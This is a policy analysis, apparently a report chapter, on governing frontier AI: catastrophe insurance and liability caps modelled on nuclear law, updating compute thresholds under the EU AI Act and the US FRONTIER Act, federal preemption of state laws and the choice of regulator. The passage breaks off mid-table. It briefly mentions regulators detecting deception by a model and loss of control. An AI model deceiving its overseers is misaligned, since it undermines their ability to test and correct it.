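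Trout finds that insurers mostly just spread the cost of small, frequent losses. They can wait for claims data and adjust their prices, and an insurer that pays for safety research may see competitors use the results for free. Some insurers reduce claims without improving safety, by helping customers hide damaging evidence. Clear and strict liability rules make that tactic less useful.

Insurers put more effort into large, concentrated risks because one bad loss could ruin them. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He also cites studies in which pollution insurance sometimes worsened routine pollution but reduced catastrophic leaks. The best results tend to come from specialised insurers, especially mutuals, which belong to their customers and so profit directly from preventing accidents.

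Trout therefore opposes requiring many AI companies to each buy perhaps $100 million of general cover. He would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, with each covered for at least $2 billion against named catastrophes such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not buy this cover from their own subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent.

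No ordinary insurer is likely to sell such a policy. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of coverage would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk.

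Insurance would do little about the original $10 trillion problem. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can offer one company at most about $20 billion in cover. If the developer had that as well as its own $100 billion, its expected liability would rise from $10 million to $12 million, while the expected loss is $1 billion. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, at least for losses that insurers could cover. He expects insurance to help more with overconfident founders, a race for customers and a shortage of shared safety research. That seems plausible, but it relies on insurers judging AI risks well. They have priced nuclear risks fairly well, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during the pandemic.

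The best rule for preventing catastrophes works poorly for compensating ordinary victims. Trout's preferred requirement covers only catastrophes, so it would not have helped people with claims against Character.AI. The broad requirement he rejects might have helped them if it covered psychological harm. A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophes and also compensate ordinary victims would probably need two rules.

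### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry accident coverage since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act also capped their liability to encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The owner of each site first buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Congressional Research Service (2025) figures give a total of

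$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the second layer can raise the total available to about $16.3 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more relief. Once payments exceed 15% of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for whom to pay first (Nuclear Regulatory Commission).

The AI industry has far fewer companies to share a loss than the nuclear industry. If six developers replaced the 95 reactors, each would owe $2.5 billion towards a second layer of the same size. The whole $16.3 billion would cover less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss. An AI disaster might also drive customers away from every developer just when the developers had to pay for it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the power companies' own property, guards against members being unable to pay by requiring them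 to have a good credit rating or provide collateral, according to AM Best. It can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after a large loss, but has never needed to.

Insurance has a mixed record of making nuclear power safer. It did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, even though power companies had been required to share each other's losses since 1975. Trout notes that the companies created an effective body to police themselves only after the accident. That body's inspections now affect the premiums that the companies' mutual insurer charges. Inspections and premiums paid in advance therefore look more promising for AI than an agreement to share losses afterward.

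The Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, includes public money for compensation from the start. According to Tran, it provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the participating states together. Tran warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

### Capped liability and a public insurer

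Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying three features of the nuclear liability system for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer would be strictly liable. It would also be the only party liable, so that insurers could put all their capacity into one policy rather than cover every company in the supply chain. Its total liability would be capped, because insurers would otherwise charge too much or refuse to sell coverage.

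Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers careless if it is well above what they could pay on their own. He doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make them take more care. But for a company worth more than $1 trillion, a $200 billion cap could protect money that victims could otherwise claim. A cap written today would have to be higher or rise with the size of the company.

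Making only the developer liable also has a drawback. Suppose a bank gives an AI tool too much access, and the tool gets into a hospital's network and locks its records. The bank would owe the hospital nothing if the event counted as a catastrophe, so the bank would need other reasons to be careful, such as direct regulation.

For losses above any cap, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer and charge each developer according to its risk. In the opening example, the charge would be $990 million, the same amount that Weil's punitive damages would add on average. The government could collect it without waiting for an accident or estimating the chance of a smaller one. But it would still have to defend the 1 in 10,000 estimate against a developer with a strong interest in a lower one. A flat charge would avoid that dispute, but developers couldn't reduce what they pay by becoming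 safer. The US oil spill fund has this weakness because oil companies pay the same tax per barrel however careful they are.

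## Writing rules that can be revised

Every number in these laws, whether a compute threshold, a fine or a liability cap, is based on conditions when it was set. Compute thresholds go out of date fastest. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that covers only the leading models today will soon cover ordinary ones.

A legislature can amend its laws, but slowly. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The package took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. That is quick for the EU, but at fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would have become about 2.6 times bigger over that period. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and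 argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this delay by letting somebody else revise parts of the law, or by writing duties that adjust without an amendment.

### Who can change what

| Method | Who can change what | Speed | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature, almost anything | Months to years | Either chamber, and in the US usually the president |
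| US agency rule | An agency, within the power Congress gave it | Often a year or more | Courts, or Congress with the president's signature |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, non-essential parts that the law names | Drafting time plus three to six months | Parliament or the Council |
| EU code of practice | Drafters chosen by the AI Office, the methods of compliance | About nine months for the first code | Nobody formally, but companies can refuse to sign |
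| Scheduled review | Officials, who often can only recommend changes | Usually every year or two | Whoever has to act on the review |
| Expiry date | Lawmakers, who must renew the rule or lose it | Fixed in advance | Anyone who can stop the renewal |
| Capability trigger | Whoever chooses and runs the tests | As soon as a model passes | A developer that avoids testing |
| Regulatory market | Private regulators, the methods; government, the goals | Possibly weeks | The official who licenses the regulators |

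A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final choice. Every regulation under the FRONTIER Act would go through this process, which is slow but produces a record that a court can examine. The European Commission's guidelines are much easier to change. The Commission could replace its one-third rule for modified models without a vote in Parliament, but a court would be free to ignore the new version.

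Codes of practice fall between the two. The AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how the office chose independent experts to lead the drafting, then collected 427 submissions in an opening consultation and 354 more on the first draft. The experts could include recent research without waiting for legislators. Companies had no veto, but the drafters knew that a code would not be much use if the largest developers refused to sign it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. It also removes an earlier power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

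Formal technical standards have taken far longer. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because of these delays. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

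A scheduled review ensures that somebody looks at a rule, but not that the rule gets updated. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

An expiry date forces a decision, but it also gives power to anyone who can obstruct the renewal. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, even though nobody had concluded that it was a bad law. Congress revived it about six weeks later. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency orders and detailed technical requirements better than the basic duty to manage catastrophic risk.

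A capability trigger needs no amendment when training becomes cheaper. If a duty begins once a model can break into a power company's control systems, it applies however little compute the developer used. The difficult part is testing for the ability. Developers may avoid looking for it, and somebody has to keep replacing the test, because one that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between models. Under Executive Order 14409, officials could change their classified test overnight, but outsiders would not know whether they had made it stricter or looser.

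### Private regulators under public goals

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a more radical arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcome it wanted and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

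A private regulator could change rules much faster. If it found a better way to detect deception by a model, it could require that method the following month, without a public consultation. It could also pay its engineers more than a government department could.

But if regulators compete, companies may choose the most lenient one. The polluting plants in Gujarat got inaccurate readings from auditors they chose and paid themselves, and a frontier AI market would have far fewer customers. If three regulators shared five developers, losing one developer would cost an average regulator 60% of its income from the scheme, compared with 0.3% if they shared a thousand.

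The government also needs an outcome it can measure. For self-driving cars, it could set a maximum number of deaths per billion kilometres and see within a few years which regulators' customers exceeded it. Catastrophes from frontier models are too rare for that, so the government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise the arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary.

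The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the idea by licensing private verifiers, but officials would still write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. That seems wiser than leaving all the rules to the market, at least until there are enough verifiers that the government can dismiss a bad one.

### Which way a threshold should move

Suppose a legislature drew a line at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to cover the leading group of models. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, covering the same group three years later requires a threshold of

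10²⁵ × 4³ = 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At fivefold growth, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10²⁷.

Now suppose that the legislature instead wanted to cover every model at least as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If these methods improve threefold a year, an assumption for illustration, the threshold has to fall to

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

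| Year | Threshold for the leading group | Threshold for a fixed level of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

By 2026, an unchanged threshold of 10²⁵ is 64 times too low for the first purpose and 27 times too high for the second. Until a regulator chooses between them, it can't tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

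Lowering the threshold could bring old models that nobody now considers dangerous under the rules. A threshold of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would cover many old models and only just exclude GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest that a falling threshold might need a second condition, such as the date of development, to leave such models out. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other rules as dangerous abilities spread to smaller models.

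The two purposes probably need separate tests. A rising compute threshold would cover the frontier, and a power to designate individual models would cover smaller ones that catch up. Without that power, raising the threshold could let a model escape regulation simply because bigger models exist.

How often officials revise the figure also matters. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months and rises sixteenfold in two years. With reviews every two years, a threshold that was right on the day of one review would be 16 times too low by the next. Setting it four times too high at the start would leave it only four times too low at the end.

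### The EU's unused power

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments to consider. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

Under the AI Act's own definition, the case for raising the threshold is stronger than the case for lowering it to account for better algorithms. The threshold identifies models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that standard rises as the frontier advances. At the same rate of growth, the 10²⁶ threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 would rise to 4 × 10²⁶ a year later.

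To change the figure, the Commission would consult experts from the member states, normally publish a draft for four weeks of comments, and adopt a delegated act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would then have three months to object, and either could extend this by another three. Parliament could reject the act by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority, but neither could rewrite it. If both said early that they would not object, the act could take effect sooner.

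The Commission has considered a change for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials planned to brief member states in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Some independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising it.

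In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported on 9 April that the threshold was unchanged, that the Commission had not committed to updating it, and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the subjects that its expert advisers discussed on 23 November. By early December, no published amendment had changed the threshold.

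There may be good reasons to wait. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, and raising the threshold then would have released some developers before the Commission had formally questioned them. But a low threshold also takes up staff time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July.

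It would be hard to force the Commission to act, because Article 51(3) sets no deadline and the Commission could argue that a change was not yet "necessary". In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but in that case the Commission had missed a deadline set in the legislation. A fixed date for publishing a decision, even a decision to leave the threshold unchanged, would make delay easier to challenge.

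The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power at any time, but any change the Commission has already made stays in force.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill's July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, requires a review at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the decision and the basis for it. A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

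The bill's criteria for setting thresholds do not fit the Under Secretary's power, which is only to raise them. Under the criteria, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Such thresholds would track a fixed level of danger more closely than a place among the leaders. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP became able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the criteria would justify a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could not set one.

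Forbidding reductions protects smaller companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach. It also gives investors some certainty, since a developer that stays below 10²⁶ FLOP would know that only Congress could bring it under the law. Congress could keep most of these benefits while allowing limited reductions. For example, it could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, but not below 10²⁵ FLOP, or designate an individual model after publishing evidence that it was dangerous.

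A mistaken increase might also be difficult to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP then turned out to be dangerous. A court might let the Under Secretary repeal the increase, since that would restore the threshold Congress chose. But a developer would argue that the Under Secretary may only "increase" thresholds. Congress should settle this before anyone has to litigate it.

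The 180-day delay is also odd. Developers need notice of new duties, but this power can only remove duties. The delay would at least give critics time to challenge an increase before it took effect.

Updates could still come late. If Congress passed the text in mid-2027, the first review might not happen until mid-2029. If writing a rule then took nine months and the rule took effect six months later, a new threshold would apply in autumn 2030. Frontier compute would have grown about 90-fold by then at the assumed rate. The Under Secretary could begin much earlier, though. An outdated compute threshold would also do less harm here than in Europe, because the bill's heavier duties also depend on revenue and spending.

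A simpler defect in the July text is that the clause on updating thresholds refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, which are numbered. A judge would probably work out what Congress meant, but correcting the references would avoid a dispute over them.

### Legal limits on delegation

For 40 years, US courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency power to define a term or fill in details, and a court then checks whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

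The decision makes precise drafting more valuable. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could probably defend a well-reasoned increase to 10²⁷ FLOP, because the bill expressly allows increases. Criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification" would also have a solid basis, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to set them. But an official who interpreted "catastrophic risk" to include mass unemployment would get no deference and would almost certainly lose, because the bill defines the term by deaths, injuries and property damage.

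Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency, so it cannot solve the problem by giving the agency unlimited discretion. The Supreme Court applied this requirement again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a telephone subsidy programme partly because the private company that helped to run it remained subordinate to the FCC. A regulatory market would likewise need officials to be able to overrule the private regulators.

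Old statutes are an especially weak basis for new AI rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A department that used a decades-old trade or safety law to halt all frontier training would be open to challenge on that ground.

Rules also stay open to challenge for a long time. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a federal regulation starts when the regulation injures the company that sues. A developer founded in 2034 could therefore challenge a rule from 2028, unless Congress set a different limit.

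The EU treaties let the Commission use delegated acts only for the non-essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and make the main political choices themselves. The Commission can raise the AI Act's training compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations within these limits because Article 51(3) expressly allows it to change the threshold. It could not use the same power to abolish the duties for models with systemic risk or extend them to every company that uses AI.

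### Flexibility, predictability and influence

Suppose a company designs a model to use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP because the threshold is 10²⁶, and halfway through training the regulator lowers it to 5 × 10²⁵. The company now needs a safety framework it did not plan for. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. Companies could plan around this forecast, and because it would not be binding, regulators could still respond to a breakthrough.

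EU legislators chose predictability when they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They set fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Businesses know when their duties begin, but they may have to comply before all the standards are ready.

Every method of updating thresholds gives companies some way to influence the result. One option Erben and colleagues examine is to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶. A developer that disclosed a run of 10²⁸ would raise the threshold to 10²⁷ for everyone, while one that kept its run secret could hold the threshold down and keep smaller rivals under regulation. If reviews happen on fixed dates instead, companies can time their projects and disclosures around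 them.

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that watches the field continuously. It can notice trends that a committee that meets only occasionally would miss, and it can react to a sudden advance. But it needs more staff, and companies cannot be sure when it will act. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers might still disclose results selectively to influence it.

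A law could combine an automatic formula with the judgment of an expert regulator. The compute threshold might rise fourfold each year unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure. The threshold would then keep rising even if the regulator did nothing, and the regulator would have to justify any larger increase. The legislature would also have to let the regulator halt the increases at short notice, because growth in compute may slow, or developers may learn to make smaller models much more dangerous.

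Regulators should follow somewhat different procedures for tightening and loosening a rule. Companies that would bear the costs of a stricter rule have good reason to comment and sue, but few of the millions of people a looser rule exposes to slightly more risk will notice. Before loosening a rule, a regulator should therefore have to name the models the rule would no longer cover, say what it knows about their abilities, and disclose its meetings with the developers that would benefit. If a danger is urgent, the regulator could tighten a rule temporarily, and the change would expire unless the regulator justified making it permanent.

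### Recognising a stale or weakened rule

Several signs suggest that a rule has gone stale:

- The number of covered models has grown far beyond what the regulator can examine, or has fallen almost to zero.
- Assessments of the models just above the threshold keep finding very little risk.
- Models below the threshold cause serious incidents or match abilities that once justified regulation.
- Every new model gets the same result on a required test.
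- The regulator has missed its own review date, or keeps issuing informal exceptions.

Others suggest that officials are loosening a rule without a good reason:

- A new threshold falls just above one company's model, and officials do not explain the choice.
- The evidence for the change comes only from companies that would benefit.
- Officials postpone a duty repeatedly without fixing the problem that caused the first delay.
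- A developer weakens its safety framework shortly before releasing a model that would have breached the old version.
- Officials replace a test but will not show that the new one detects the same dangers.

None of these signs is proof. A threshold may land just above one model by coincidence, and a company may have learned something that makes an old safeguard pointless. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold shows the first sign of staleness, since tens of models may soon exceed it. The technical case for raising it may be sound even though France and Germany want to help local companies, but because they do, the Commission should publish a list of the models that a higher threshold would no longer cover.

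## Choosing which government and which agency should act

A rule stays current only if someone with the power to change it notices when it is out of date. In the United States, the binding laws on frontier AI come from three states, while the federal government relies mostly on promises. Congress may soon preempt the state laws, meaning that federal law would override them.

### One national rule or several state laws

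Companies want a national rule partly because of cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, says inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw services from the most difficult states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Only a handful of the 131 laws concern frontier training, and those impose their most extensive duties on very large companies. The $600 billion estimate is therefore weak evidence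 against laws like California's SB 53.

A better argument for federal action is that a catastrophe would harm people across state borders. States also lack the federal government's classified intelligence, and a developer that changes a model to satisfy California changes it for people in Ohio too, who cannot vote in California. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

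The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a federal one. States can also try out ideas. Illinois will test mandatory audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act uses California's compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

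Even without a new law, the White House can discourage states from experimenting with AI regulation. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

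A national law regulating frontier developers would be better than several state laws, provided it is at least as strong. Preempting the state laws without passing such a law would remove the only binding American rules on these developers.

### What each proposal would displace

| Measure | Status | State laws at risk | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Those the administration considers "onerous", if it wins in court or the state gives way | Until revoked |
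| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Pending bill, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | No expiry date |
| Rep. Trahan's revision | Summary only, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Not known |
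| Anthropic's framework | Proposal, June 2026 | A narrow set, and only if the federal law is strong enough | Not known |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to put pressure on states over their AI laws, which an executive order cannot repeal. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the onerous laws within 90 days, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed that review among several stalled parts of the plan.

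In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The lawsuits may have helped weaken the law.

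The Great American AI Act was the first version of what became the FRONTIER Act. Its three-year freeze would not have applied to general laws or to rules for AI after release. Accounts differ on whether it would have displaced the three frontier laws. Samp, Tobey and colleagues, in *US Federal*, think the draft could displace all of them, whereas the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says it would not override them. The first reading fits the wording better, because SB 53 applies to companies on the basis that they train large models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

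The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but never expires. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own June proposal, and then only in a "surgical" way.

Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, so someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours but only after someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours but covers every loss of control. Each law is stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting a state add any duty that a company can meet while also obeying the federal law.

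### Which state laws would survive the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas.

| State rule | Likely result under the July text |
|---|---|
| Published safety plans, model reports and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced, if "new" includes duties that already exist |
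| Illinois audits | Displaced, on the same condition |
| Licences that make outside approval a condition of training or release on catastrophic-risk grounds | Blocked |
| Whistleblower protections, such as California's | Survive, because they are outside the three areas |
| Negligence law, and California's AB 316 on autonomous AI | Survive |
| Rules for companies and people that use AI, such as employers | Survive |
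| Rules protecting minors from AI systems | Survive |
| Rules on what AI state governments buy and use | Survive |

The word "new" causes the most doubt. It could mean duties created after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or duties beyond those in federal law. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports reading the clause to displace existing state laws, since it describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress could settle the question by naming those laws in the clause.

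Preemption would also cover developers the bill does not regulate. The bill's duties apply to developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but section 9's preemption covers anyone who builds an AI model. If a laboratory trained a dangerous biology model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a state could not require it to disclose its catastrophic-risk tests, and the federal law would not.

The clause on incident reports is even broader, because it covers "safety or security incidents" without limiting them to catastrophic risks. A state law that required developers to report failures of medical AI might face a legal challenge. ARI has warned that loose drafting could affect protections for patients and consumers in this way.

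But the three areas do not include a duty to make models safe, so a state could argue that it may still require developers to take reasonable care, as long as it does not ask for plans, audits or reports. Developers would reply that the bill protects state rules for users only if those rules put no duties on model development, which suggests that Congress wanted to keep states from regulating that development.

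States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive reports and could sue for the same fines as the federal government. If the federal government sued over the same breach, the state's case would have to wait. State enforcement would help if federal officials were reluctant to act against a favoured company.

### Choosing an agency

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Power over developers | Staff and money |
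|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Low: answers to the commerce secretary | Voluntary agreements | June draft offered $100 million a year |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act) | New office | Low: the secretary appoints the head | Rules, licences for verifiers and access to reports | No budget in the July text |
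| Group led by the National Security Agency | Strongest on cyber | Low: answers to the president and uses secret criteria | Voluntary review | Not public |
| EU AI Office | Model evaluation, with outside scientific advisers | Moderate: part of the European Commission | Documents, model access and fines | 36 people in the evaluation unit |
| New dedicated agency | Has to recruit | Depends on its statute | Depends on its statute | Starts from nothing |

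CAISI already knows how to test models but cannot force a developer to hand one over. The Great American AI Act draft would have established it in law, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that its funding would have been $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

The bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, and critics object that this barely establishes an office. The July text has no section setting up the office, no funding for it and no special power to hire technical experts. The fees it charges large developers may cover only the cost of running a register of them. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and modified models. The commerce secretary would choose this official without the Senate vote that the department's existing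 under secretaries need, which would leave the official little protection from the secretary.

The security agencies are probably the best judges of whether a model could break into a power company's systems, and they can compare the model's abilities with what foreign spies can already do. But they are a poor choice to run the whole regulatory system, because much of their work is secret and the job would draw them into auditing company boards and protecting whistleblowers.

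The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies, but Stan counted only 36 people in its evaluation unit, or three or four for each company that received the first safety questions. That is enough people to read a safety report closely, but not many to test several models per company, especially if a developer sends a large team to dispute the results.

A new agency could have fixed terms for its leaders, higher pay and no duty to promote American business. But the White House prefers to rely on existing agencies, and a new one would take time to hire people. A fixed term protects an official only if the courts let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss them. The quickest workable arrangement might be to put CAISI's testers under an official with the FRONTIER Act's powers and a separate budget, with the security agencies supplying classified advice. The regulator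 would still answer to a president who could punish or favour particular companies, so published reasons and a right of appeal would matter more than the choice of agency.

### The EU's reach over foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. Selling mostly outside Europe gives a developer little protection from a large fine, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover. A developer can avoid these duties by staying out of the European market, but it would give up a large source of income.

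The US government regards much of this as foreigners regulating American industry. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and that December his trade office threatened to restrict European service companies in return. European officials deciding whether to fine an American developer therefore have to consider possible retaliation against exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The Commission still has the legal power to act, but it may be slower to use it.

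### Britain and China

Britain has expertise in testing frontier AI but no law specific to it. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models through agreements with developers. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it has not enacted them. A developer can therefore refuse a test without breaking a law specific to frontier AI.

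China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company offering certain services to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register them, and the rules heavily emphasise politically acceptable content. They do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they mostly do not cover the internal use that worries American and European legislators. China's national framework on AI safety, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control but is voluntary. In July 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Beijing evidently accepts that governments should discuss these risks, but it has not agreed to let foreigners inspect its training runs.

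### Whether training would move abroad

Opponents of strict national rules say that developers would train elsewhere or that foreign rivals would overtake them. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on AI and an audit regime costs it $50 million, or 0.5%. To move, the developer would have to find new power supplies, data centres and staff, and it would still have to comply if the law applied to everyone selling in the country. The objection is stronger against a ban on large training runs within a country's borders, because a subsidiary abroad could do the training.

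The objection about foreign competition is strongest against a long pause. Even a law that stopped every American company from moving its training abroad could not slow a Chinese company. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) accepts that a country slowing down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed halting the development of more advanced AI, but opponents of a halt make the same point about foreign competition.

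### Limits in proposed international agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement. Four focus on verification and leave the compute limit open. The other four, led by Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre, specify a limit.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | Speed limit for a cluster |
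|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and others | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None, but monitoring starts at 16 H100 chips |
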